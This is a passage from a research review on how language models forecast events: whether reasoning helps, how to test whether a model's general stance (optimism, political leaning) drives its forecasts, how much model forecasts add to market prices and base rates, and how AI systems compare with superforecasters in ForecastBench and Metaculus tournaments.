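In forecasting itself, larger models seem to gain more from reasoning than Eternis-Forecaster did. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* reports that a plain search agent using GPT-5.4 was markedly less accurate on 90 Polymarket questions when set to low reasoning effort, though that setting may also have affected how well it searched. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 became more accurate with each increase in its reasoning budget, but with diminishing gains. Calibration may not improve similarly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was the worst calibrated of several models tested on 300 Kalshi questions, although its accuracy was similar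 to the others'.

These studies varied the amount of reasoning or compared different models, which is a weaker test than a forced answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that one commercial model gained 2.7 points from reasoning compared with answers it had merely been asked to give directly, and 16.0 points compared with forced answers. Many models write out some reasoning even when told not to, which makes reasoning look less useful than it is. The forecasting team used forced answers, so this problem cannot explain the small gain of 1.9 points it measured. Repeating the test on the strongest models will be difficult, because developers of flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off.

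Most leading forecasting systems also search for news while they reason, so they get much of their evidence after they start reasoning. A forced answer at the start would then be a true prior, at least with respect to everything the system finds later. Forcing another answer after each search result would show how far that result moved the forecast.

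## Predicting forecasts from a model's general stance

A model that settles on a forecast before it starts reasoning may be relying on the articles in its prompt, facts it learned in training, or a stance such as optimism or a political view. A stance is hard to spot in a single forecast, because a model could arrive at 65% through either optimism or evidence, so researchers must look for a pattern across many unrelated questions. The most direct way is to predict the model's forecasts from its stance alone, ignoring the evidence. The more closely these predictions match, the more reason there is to doubt that the evidence affected the model's forecasts.

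### The stance-only test

The full test has six steps:

1. Measure the model's stance with items that share no facts with the forecasting questions. If those questions are about wars and elections, a test of optimism could ask how likely a student is to pass an exam.
2. Mark which answer the stance favours on each forecasting question. An optimist should lean towards "yes" on whether a ceasefire will hold and "no" on whether a strike will spread. Whoever does the marking should not see the forecasts.
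3. Fit a simple predictor on half of the questions. It needs only two numbers, the model's average forecast where the stance favours "yes" and its average where the stance favours "no".
4. Use those two averages to predict the model's forecasts on the other half.
5. Build a second predictor that sees the evidence, for example through readers' ratings of which way the articles point, and compare the two.
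6. Reverse the evidence, so that the articles point the other way, and see how far the forecasts move.

This test shows whether a model's general stance is enough to predict its forecast, while the Martingale Score measures whether the model's current belief predicts its next update.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two models answer the same questions, with equal numbers of questions in each row, and the table gives their average forecasts:

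| Stance favours | Evidence favours | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| Yes | No | 62% | 42% |
| No | Yes | 38% | 58% |
| No | No | 30% | 30% |

Models A and B give identical forecasts when stance and evidence agree, so the test needs many questions where the two conflict. The stance-only predictor predicts 66% or 34% for model A, and 56% or 44% for model B. If each model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, stance explains 64% of the variation in A's forecasts and 9% in B's, while evidence explains 4% in A's and 49% in B's. Reversing the evidence moves A's forecasts by 8 points and B's by 28.

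With only one model, the gap between 66% and 34% could come from the questions, because good outcomes may be more likely in that set. Running several models with different stances on the same questions controls for this. If the optimistic models give higher forecasts than the pessimistic ones for the same hopeful outcomes, the questions cannot explain the difference.

The items in the first step also need neutral wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that politically loaded terms shift the stance a model expresses, and that assumptions built into a question had a significant effect on all seven models in its main analysis. Some models are more sensitive to wording than others. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the form of the question had no effect on GPT-4o but changed Grok-3-mini's stance more than any other method.

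There appears to be no published study that runs this whole test on forecasts. Several studies cover parts of it.

### The closest study uses stocks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, had six models decide whether to buy or sell each of 427 large US stocks. Each prompt contained equally many arguments for buying and for selling, and every argument predicted a price change of 5%. With the evidence balanced, a consistent choice should reveal a preference. The team repeated each decision ten times with the arguments in random order and calculated:

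preference score = |buy decisions − sell decisions| / 10

Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96, depending on the sector, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 0.33 and 0.54. The lower scores are weak evidence of a preference, because a model that chose at random would average about 0.25. Ten random choices seldom split evenly, and an imbalance in either direction raises the score.

The team then strengthened the case against each model's most strongly preferred sector, either by giving three opposing arguments and two supporting ones or by having the opposing arguments predict a 10% change. According to the paper, models often kept their original choice. This is close to the last step of the stance-only test, but the team measured each preference on the same stocks they later used to test it. A model's preference may therefore reflect specific information about a company, which one extra argument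 need not outweigh. The models also made buy-or-sell decisions, which reveal much less about an update than probabilities do.

A later paper, *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), tests whether a small change inside a model can adjust a measured investment preference. The same approach could make the stance-only test causal. Researchers would strengthen or weaken a stance and check whether forecasts on unrelated questions changed with it.

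### Optimism or a habit of saying yes

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure optimism in probabilities. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop adding online sales, and asked models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. Their measure, in percentage points, is:

Skew = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

A positive Skew counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Of the 16 models, 14 had a positive average Skew, with GLM-4.7-flash the highest at +16.6. The other two were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

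These labels are misleading because Skew measures whether a model gives high or low probabilities to whatever outcome the question names. The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the result. A model that gives success an unjustified 90% and failure 10% has a Skew of zero, while one that gives success 40% and failure 70% has a Skew of +10 and counts as an optimist.

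Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answers of six models to each kind of question, which allow a better comparison. All six models saw the same scenarios, so the gap between their two averages shows which models are more hopeful than others:

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
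| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

By this measure, Gemini Pro 3.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are more pessimistic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, supposedly the pessimistic model. Cho and Koshiyama themselves note that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities.

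The habit still counts as a stance, and it seems to depend heavily on *post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their post-trained versions. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. They suggest that the companies' different training rewards may explain the split, but they did not test this.

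Real forecasts show a similar leaning. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, three older models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A stance-only predictor could exploit this leaning using only the question's wording. Asking every question in both directions, as OptimismBench does, makes it possible to measure and remove the leaning.

Evidence affected the forecasts more than the habit did. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it and Skew was zero. Replacing one added sentence of bad news with one of good news raised GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. But in a separate test where the evidence grew steadily stronger, five models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons.

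A stance measured with one kind of question may not carry over to another. Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. All seven had a positive Skew on probabilities, but six had a negative Skew on these recommendations, meaning they gave both options low ratings. A profile based on probabilities could therefore mislead someone who uses the same model for advice.

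### Political leanings and Harris's popularity

Researchers have measured political stances in far more detail than optimism. *IssueBench* (2025), for example, found that every model it tested leaned towards the positions of Democratic voters on 20 US issues. If that leaning affects forecasts, models should overestimate how popular Democratic politicians are.

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, found an error in that direction. They used almost daily answers from the 2024 US presidential campaign, in which models predicted how voters would rate the candidates in exit polls. All nine model set-ups they analysed overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability on average. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls, and two versions of GPT-4 gave estimates above 80%. The gap persisted through the campaign, and access to web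 search did not consistently reduce it. Many models gave exactly the same answer for several days in a row.

The study did not measure the models' own political views, so this pattern may not come from a stance that resists evidence, although it resembles one. Parikh and colleagues point out that the models were estimating public opinion, which they may have learned from unrepresentative text. Harris had also become the candidate only months earlier, so the training data contained less about her than about Donald Trump. Errors on Trump's favourability were smaller, and their direction depended on which poll was the benchmark. Three of the five polls covered all adults, while the prompt asked about voters, which could explain some of the gap.

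Two politicians are too few to distinguish a political leaning from a mistake about one person. A better test would measure each model's policy views and check whether the models furthest to the left also overestimated Harris the most. It would then repeat the comparison with many politicians from both parties. The models' estimates for Harris varied widely, and such a test could help show whether their policy views explain the differences.

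The leaning can also come from the articles a model reads. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, studied 65 prediction markets on who would control places in Ukraine. Given little more than market prices, three models put the probability of Russian capture an average of 2.0 points above the market. Adding English-language news, maps and traders' comments raised the gap to 3.4 points, and adding Ukrainian military sources brought it back down. The stance-only test therefore needs a condition without articles, because otherwise a slant in the news can be mistaken for a stance in the model.

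Khandoga and colleagues also report that when the English material pushed a forecast towards capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 3 of the 65 markets resolved "yes". Prices must mostly have fallen, so even random upward pushes would usually have been wrong. It is therefore unsurprising that a fourth model had about the same error rate, even though its training data included the outcomes.

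### How stable a stance is

A model's general stance can predict its forecasts only if the stance stays roughly the same from run to run. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two questionnaires designed for people, ten times each. One questionnaire has 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Scores varied less between runs of the same model than between models, and rewording every item changed the scores by only 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

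The other questionnaire has 42 questions on subjects such as human nature and the sources of knowledge. Two runs of the same model differed on 13% of them, compared with 22% for runs of different models. Such answers are stable enough to tell models apart when averaged over several runs, but a single run would be a noisy measure of stance.

The models described the world as less good and less safe than people do. Llama 3.1 70B was the only model for which the team could compare base and post-trained versions. The base version's descriptions were close to the human range, and the post-trained version's were gloomier. In OptimismBench, post-training raised the same model's Skew from −3.1 to +12.2, which Cho and Koshiyama count as a move towards optimism. The two results are compatible if Skew measures how readily a model gives high probabilities. They also show why a study needs to check that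 its measure of stance predicts something other than its own scores.

Context can shift these outlooks. The models gave more positive answers after long conversations between two copies of themselves. Language may matter too. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the prompt's language accounts for about five times as much of the variation in political neutrality as the choice of model does. OptimismBench found the reverse for Skew, which differed 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. This may be partly because the language effect in *Clash of Languages* depends almost entirely on the topic, so it would tend to cancel out in an average over 60 scenarios. It is safest to measure stance with the same language, instructions and preceding text as the forecasts.

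A stable stance may still give way to good arguments. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, collected arguments on 107 disputed US issues, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Without any arguments, models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 39% of the combinations of model and issue. The researchers then supplied arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mix, or equal numbers for each side. Their open-mindedness score for an issue is:

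score = (100 / 9) × sum of (weight × change in the share of "pro" answers)

This measure counts only conditions in which the model's most common answer switches sides. Each of these conditions has a weight of 1 if the arguments are one-sided, 2 if they are a three-to-one mix and 3 if they are balanced.

Five models averaged between 5.2 and 7.1 out of 100 across all the issues, but a sensible model could not score near 100. A model that started entirely on the "pro" side, switched completely whenever most of the arguments were "con", and otherwise kept its position would score 33. The formula also gives the most weight to switches after balanced arguments, which provide the least reason to switch. A high score can therefore come from instability as well as from openness to evidence.

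Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues when it was given no arguments. It favoured removal every time after reading one side and opposed it 97% of the time after reading the other. Llama 3.1 405B always took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care law, when it read only arguments against it. When a single argument in favour was included, it took a negative view only 7% of the time, even though most of the arguments were still against the law. Some models moved away from the arguments they read. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more supportive of banning TikTok after reading only the case against a ban.

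These are older models, and the issues are matters of opinion, so no outcome or likelihood ratio can show how far a model should have moved. The results do suggest that a model can hold a strong stance on an issue and still respond strongly to new material. Measuring the stance without changing the evidence would miss this.

### Errors that different models share

If models learn their stances from similar text, different models might make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested this by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The average correlation in errors between pairs of models was 0.77, and the paper concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

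The figure does not support that conclusion, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models' errors on the same question always contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick random numbers near 50%. When an event happens, both have an error of about −0.5, and when it does not, both have an error of about +0.5. The expected correlation is:

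error correlation = b(1−b) / [b(1−b) + v]

Here *b* is the share of events that happen and *v* is the variance of each forecaster's forecasts. If half of the events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the forecasters' errors correlate at 0.96. A standard deviation of 0.27 would lower the correlation to 0.77.

Skilled forecasters have the same problem. If half of the events happen, two perfectly calibrated forecasters who always answer 70% or 30% and rely on completely separate evidence would have errors that correlate at 0.84. The paper compares its 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between members of human crowds, but those come from other research. A fair comparison would use human forecasts on the same 568 questions.

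To hold the outcome fixed, researchers need to calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved "yes" and questions that resolved "no". Within each group, a correlation between errors is a correlation between forecasts. Even that could reflect good judgment, since any two competent forecasters will agree that some events are more likely than others. Researchers could also subtract the human crowd's forecast on the same date from each model's forecast, using the crowd as a rough measure of what public evidence justified. If the models still differed from the crowd in the same direction on the same questions, they would share something beyond that evidence, such as a stance or outdated facts.

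Another part of the same paper shows how much controlling for the outcome can matter. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, the crowd's forecasts later moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. Once the analysis accounted for both sets of forecasts moving towards the truth, the models' apparent influence was no longer distinguishable from zero. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence.

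### When a stance summarises evidence

People's forecasts also follow their general outlook. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments in 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for the end of 2025. This link is not automatic, because a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still believe that benchmarks are a poor guide to when machines will match people.

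People's outlook on AI predicted their forecasts, but did not make those forecasts clearly more or less accurate. Those who expected human-level AI later were slightly more accurate on the benchmark questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results did not consistently support either outlook, as the median forecast was too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high on a software one (88%, against 81%).

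The survey is also not a stance-only test, because beliefs about human-level AI and forecasts of benchmark scores are based on the same facts. Someone who has watched scores climb for years has a reason to expect both human-level AI and higher scores. That person's general view partly summarizes evidence, so forecasts that agree with it may be reasonable. A model could likewise be pessimistic about construction deadlines because its training data describe thousands of late projects. Its stance would predict its forecasts on new projects very well, and those forecasts might be right.

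Outcomes can help distinguish a well-founded stance from a bias. In the invented example, model A's forecasts average 66% on questions where its stance favours "yes". If about 66% of those events happen, the stance has worked as a good base rate. If only 50% happen, the forecasts are 16 points too high on average. The check needs many questions because with 100 questions, the share of events that happen has a standard error of about 5 points.

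Even a well-founded stance should act only as a prior. It can justify a forecast that stays above 50% after the evidence is reversed, but it does not justify giving new evidence less weight. When both stance and evidence favour "yes", model A gives 70%. Reversing the evidence lowers this to 62%, a change of 0.36 in log-odds. A change that small is correct only if the articles were very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in each direction.

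## What a model adds to a base rate or market price

A well-founded stance can work as a good base rate, but it adds little for someone who already knows the base rate. A model that repeats the market price likewise adds little for someone who already knows the price. To find out what a model adds, researchers combine its forecast with the existing one and check whether the Brier score falls.

### The best mix of two forecasts

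The simplest combination is a weighted average:

combined forecast = (1 − w) × market + w × model

With w at 25%, a market price of 40% and a model forecast of 60% combine to 45%. If a forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome, the combined error is the same weighted average of the two errors. Squaring it and averaging over the questions gives:

combined Brier score = (1 − w)² × M + w² × L + 2w(1 − w) × C

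M is the market's Brier score, L is the language model's, and C is the average product of their errors, which is high when both miss in the same direction on the same questions. The score is lowest when:

best w = (M − C) / (M + L − 2C)

At that weight, the score is lower than the market's by (M − C)² / (M + L − 2C). The model therefore earns a positive weight whenever C is below M, even if its own score is worse than the market's. Suppose the market scores 0.16 and the model 0.20:

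| Average product of errors (C) | Best weight on the model | Combined Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0% | 0.160 |
| 0.14 | 25% | 0.155 |
| 0.12 | 33% | 0.147 |
| 0.10 | 38% | 0.138 |

The weight matters as well. In the second row, a plain 50–50 average would score 0.160, no better than the market alone.

The improvement formula contains a square, so its value is never negative, and even a useless model will seem to help slightly on the questions used to choose the weight w. A fair test measures the improvement on a different set of questions.

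### Where models improve on the available forecast

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) ran such a test in *Competence-Gated Pooling of Language Models and Priors for Event Forecasting*, using 2,357 resolved questions from ForecastBench. Four small Qwen models and Gemini 2.5 Flash forecast each question without searching for news or seeing the available forecast. For most questions, the available forecast was a market price or a crowd forecast. For 172 questions about data series, such as US economic statistics, it was the share of other questions from the same source that had resolved "yes".

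The available forecasts scored 0.0771. Adding the models with one set of weights for every question gave 0.0759, which was not a significant improvement. The team then fitted separate weights for each source of questions, pulling them towards the overall weights where a source had few resolved questions. This lowered the score to 0.0732 (p = 0.001). For comparison, always answering 18.5%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would score 0.151. The available forecasts alone reduced that score by about half, and adding the models reduced it by less than 3 percentage points more.

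On 1,294 ForecastBench questions with real market prices, the same method gave the models little weight and produced no significant gain (p = 0.42). The difference may be due to the models' general knowledge. A source's overall rate of "yes" is the same for all its questions, so knowing a little about inflation or armed conflict can improve on it, whereas a market price already reflects much of what traders know. On the data questions, the models also improved on a standard statistical extrapolation of each series, from 0.172 to 0.160.

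Data questions made up only 7% of the full set, so they may not explain the whole gain. A later version of the paper, with 4,974 questions and four other models, gives results by source. It first recalibrates the available forecast, so that correcting a habitual error in the price does not count as the models' contribution. These are five of its nine sources:

| Source of questions | Improvement in Brier score | 95% interval |
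|---|---|---|
| FRED (US economic data) | 0.0079 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |
| INFER (forecasting crowd) | 0.0048 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
| Manifold (play-money market) | 0.0037 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| Polymarket (real-money market) | 0.0004 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Yahoo Finance (share prices) | 0.0003 | −0.0002 to 0.0009 |

The models also seemed to add more on questions with fewer participants. Their combined weight was about 20% on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and about 3% on the quarter with the most. Tiwari and colleagues caution that this does not prove that more participation makes a price more accurate. But the difference suggests that the models mainly added information that was missing from thinly traded markets.

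In a larger study, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research analysed 25 rounds of ForecastBench questions from July 2024 to May 2026. Across market questions as a whole, adding a typical model's forecast to the price raised the probability given to the actual outcome by only about 0.1% in relative terms, and newer models did no better than older ones. By the same measure, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) added about 9%, though that figure comes from only 23 people in one round.

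Most of the models in these studies did not search for information, which limits what information they could have that traders lacked. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system that does search. On heavily traded markets, its forecasts were less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone, as the formula allows.

Subtracting the market's Brier score from each model's would not show how much a model adds when combined with the market price. On a shared set of questions, it subtracts the same number from every model, so the ranking stays the same and a model that closely copies the price can come first. Copying also reduces what a model adds. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the available forecast, the models became more accurate on their own, but their contribution to the combined forecast fell by about half. This is a reason to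 be careful with contests that give every system the crowd forecast.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when its forecast deserves weight, so the weights have to be based on past results. In the first version of the study, the four Qwen models were no more confident on questions where they beat the available forecast than on the others, and one was clearly less confident on the questions where it beat the forecast.

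### History, prices or caution

A forecasting system can also assign each question entirely to one method. Wang (2026) tested this in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* with ReliabilityRoute, a set of rules that chooses a method based on features such as the amount of comparable history, whether there is a market price and how far away the resolution date is.

One method uses historical analogues. To forecast whether an economic series will rise over the next 30 days, it checks how often the series rose over past 30-day periods. A more conservative method takes the median of five forecasts based on different groups of evidence, including any market price. On questions from October 2025, each method won on some sources (Brier scores, lower is better):

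| Source of questions | Historical analogues | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED (armed conflict) | 0.111 | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| FRED (US economic data) | 0.229 | 0.256 |
| DBnomics (other data series) | 0.247 | 0.233 |
| Yahoo Finance (share prices) | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Polymarket | 0.021 | 0.017 |

Past violence helps predict conflict because places with many violent incidents tend to keep having them. For share prices, neither method did noticeably better than the score of 0.25 from always answering 50%.

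Picking the right method in advance proved difficult. Across 16 sets of questions from 2025, ReliabilityRoute averaged 0.1839 when it adjusted its rules after each set, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.1841 average for using historical analogues whenever possible. A simpler approach used the method that had done best on each source in 2024. It scored 0.195 on the October questions, worse than the 0.188 from historical analogues alone. Weights fitted to past results can fail in the same way when the questions change.

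Wang's experiment shows that the most useful evidence differs from one source to another. It is weak evidence for Wang's conclusion that more reasoning is not always better, because its methods combine numbers with fixed formulas and no language model reasons about the questions.

### Murphy's running record of beliefs

How much an agent's research adds also depends on how the agent keeps track of what it finds. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) is the April version of the work on the agent discussed in earlier sections. At every step, the model rewrites a short record of its probability, its confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. The model chooses each new probability itself, so despite the paper's title, the updates need not follow Bayes' rule.

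One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent started at 50%, dropped to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail, then rose to 65% when it found President Trump's executive order. It stayed there through several more searches, then lowered its forecast to 28% when it submitted its answer, reasoning that the site used static map images that would take years to update. The site did not make the change in time. The agent made the final drop after reconsidering material it already had, so anyone comparing forecasts before and after each search would have attributed the drop to the wrong piece of evidence, or to none.

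Murphy tested the parts of the system on 400 ForecastBench questions using the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Removing web search lowered the index by 4.6 points, running all the searches at once instead of one after another lowered it by 3.8, and removing the record lowered it by 3.0. Removing search lowered the index by 8.4 points on market questions but only 0.7 on questions about data series. In the current version of the paper, the record helps two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4.

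On market questions, the agent scored better than the market price alone only when it could see the price. Its Brier score was about 0.052 without the price and about 0.025 with it, compared with about 0.034 for the price alone. The full system's advantage over the price was statistically significant in the April version but is not in the current version.

Murphy also tried *shrinkage*, which means pulling a forecast towards a prior to reduce the effect of noise. Suppose the true probabilities vary around a known base rate with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each run of a model adds an independent random error. The best weight on the model is then:

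best w = variance of true probabilities / (variance of true probabilities + variance of error)

If the error has a standard deviation of 0.094, which is typical for Murphy's agent, the best weighting puts 82% on the agent's forecast and 18% on the base rate. Averaging five runs cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises the best weight on the forecast to 96%, so shrinking the average toward the base rate would improve it little.

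This may explain why shrinkage had mixed results. Murphy averaged five runs, then used the data to choose how far to pull the forecasts towards 50%. The best amount on ForecastBench was zero, though some shrinkage helped on a smaller set of 113 Metaculus questions. The historical base rates barely affected the full agent, but they lowered the same model's index by almost 8 points on data questions when it had no search or tools, probably because it couldn't check whether the rates suited the question.

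### Lopsided question sets

A forecaster who knows only the base rate can look skilled on a lopsided set of questions. If 85% of questions resolve "no", always forecasting a 15% chance of "yes" gives a Brier score of 0.1275, about half the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% (lower is better).

A forecaster with real information can score worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. Suppose 15 of 100 events happen. A cautious forecaster gives 60% to 20 of the events, of which 11 happen, and 30% to the other 80, of which 4 happen. These forecasts separate the two groups well but are too high, and their Brier score is 0.138, worse than the 0.128 from giving every event 15%. A weighted average of the two forecasts scores 0.118 at the best weighting, which puts 41% on the forecaster and 59% on the constant. Comparing only their separate scores would not show that the forecaster improves on the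 base rate when the two are combined.

An average score over all market questions can also hide what forecasters add on the uncertain ones. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Forecasters compared best with the market on questions priced closest to 50%.

When most events in a test set don't happen, a model can score well just by giving low forecasts. An early study, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, compared Google's PaLM 2 with an internal prediction market in which Google employees traded. On 78 events, the model's simplest prompt scored 0.1221 and the market scored 0.1334 (lower is better). The published scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened. PaLM 2's average forecast was 25% and the market's was 33%, so the model's lower forecasts suited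 this set.

When the researchers gave "yes" and "no" outcomes equal weight, the market scored better, at 0.1746 to 0.1955. But equal weighting has its own bias, because it rewards forecasts that are too high, as the market's were. If a quarter of events happen, always forecasting 25% gets an equally weighted score of 0.3125, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

PaLM 2's forecasts for the opposite of each event were better evidence that it had some information about the events. Subtracting these forecasts from 1 raised its average forecast to 40% and worsened its score to 0.1814, so it had beaten the market only with the original wording. Always forecasting 25% would still have scored worse, at about 0.19.

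### Recalled knowledge or fresh evidence

Added value shows that a model's forecast contains useful information that the other forecast lacks, but it doesn't show where that information came from. Tiwari and colleagues tested models that read no news, so the models' contribution came from their training and the wording of the questions. It could include remembered outcomes, although the gain was about the same on questions that resolved in June 2025 or later (0.0805 to 0.0767), when fewer answers could have been in the training data.

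A model that adds nothing to a market price may still follow the evidence closely. If it reads the same reports as the traders and updates by the right amount, its forecast will match the price and receive no weight when the two are combined. The same model could be very useful on a question that has no market.

A fuller test would combine three forecasts: the market price, the model's forecast without news and its forecast with news. If adding the forecast with news to the other two lowers the Brier score on new questions, the model has drawn information from the news that was in neither the price nor its own prior. Murphy's comparison with and without search, a partial version of this test, shows that the agent's research improved its forecasts on market questions. But the agent could not see the price in that comparison, so traders may already have known what it found.

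## Tournaments against human forecasters

Tournaments score models against people with strong forecasting records, providing another human benchmark besides market prices. The questions are still open when forecasts are submitted, so no model can have learned the outcomes in training. By late 2026, the best AI systems were scoring about as well as the best people in ForecastBench, Metaculus FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup. None of these contests directly measures whether forecasts follow the news, and on ForecastBench the leading systems have access to a crowd forecast before they answer.

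### How the three contests work

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The benchmark has two leaderboards (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). Models on the Baseline leaderboard have no tools and do not see the market's forecast. On the Tournament leaderboard, developers can add search, extra training or combinations of models, and each market question comes with the market's forecast from about ten days before the models' forecasts are due.

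The human scores date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each made one set of forecasts. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions it uses the price on the day forecasts were due:

adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − market's squared error

A negative average means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from forecasters' results. The institute gives the two kinds of question equal weight and reports a Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

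FutureEval gives some of the same questions to bots and to ten professional forecasters, or "Pros". Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions and the Pros answered 99 of them. Questions were yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numerical, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts. A bot could therefore use news up to three days more recent than the news available to a Pro who answered immediately and never updated the forecast.

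Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions cannot earn a bot its place. It then combines each team's forecasts and compares them when the question closes:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

The score compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave an event 60% and the Pros gave it 75%, the bots score −22 if it happens. If it doesn't happen, the bots score +47, because they gave "no" a 40% chance and the Pros gave it only 25%.

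In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete in a single ranking on about fifty questions a season. Metaculus releases a batch of topical questions each week and offers $5,000 in prizes, which bots cannot win (Metaculus, 2026). Points add up across questions, so forecasters who answer more of them have an advantage, which makes some rankings look better than they are. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

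### The record

The FutureEval bot team has never outscored the Pros, but it has nearly caught up:

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
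| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its approximate interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. On this scale, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did, while −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 do not overlap, so the bots have almost certainly improved relative to the Pros.

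Pros still ranked higher individually, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, when four of them beat every bot. The choice of bots also affects the team's score, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

On ForecastBench, the best model in October 2025 was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extended the trend linearly and projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information and combines several models. It was also the first system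 to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by October the best AI systems scored 68.8 on the index and the superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. A score of 68.9 is far from perfect foresight, since someone would earn it by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not.

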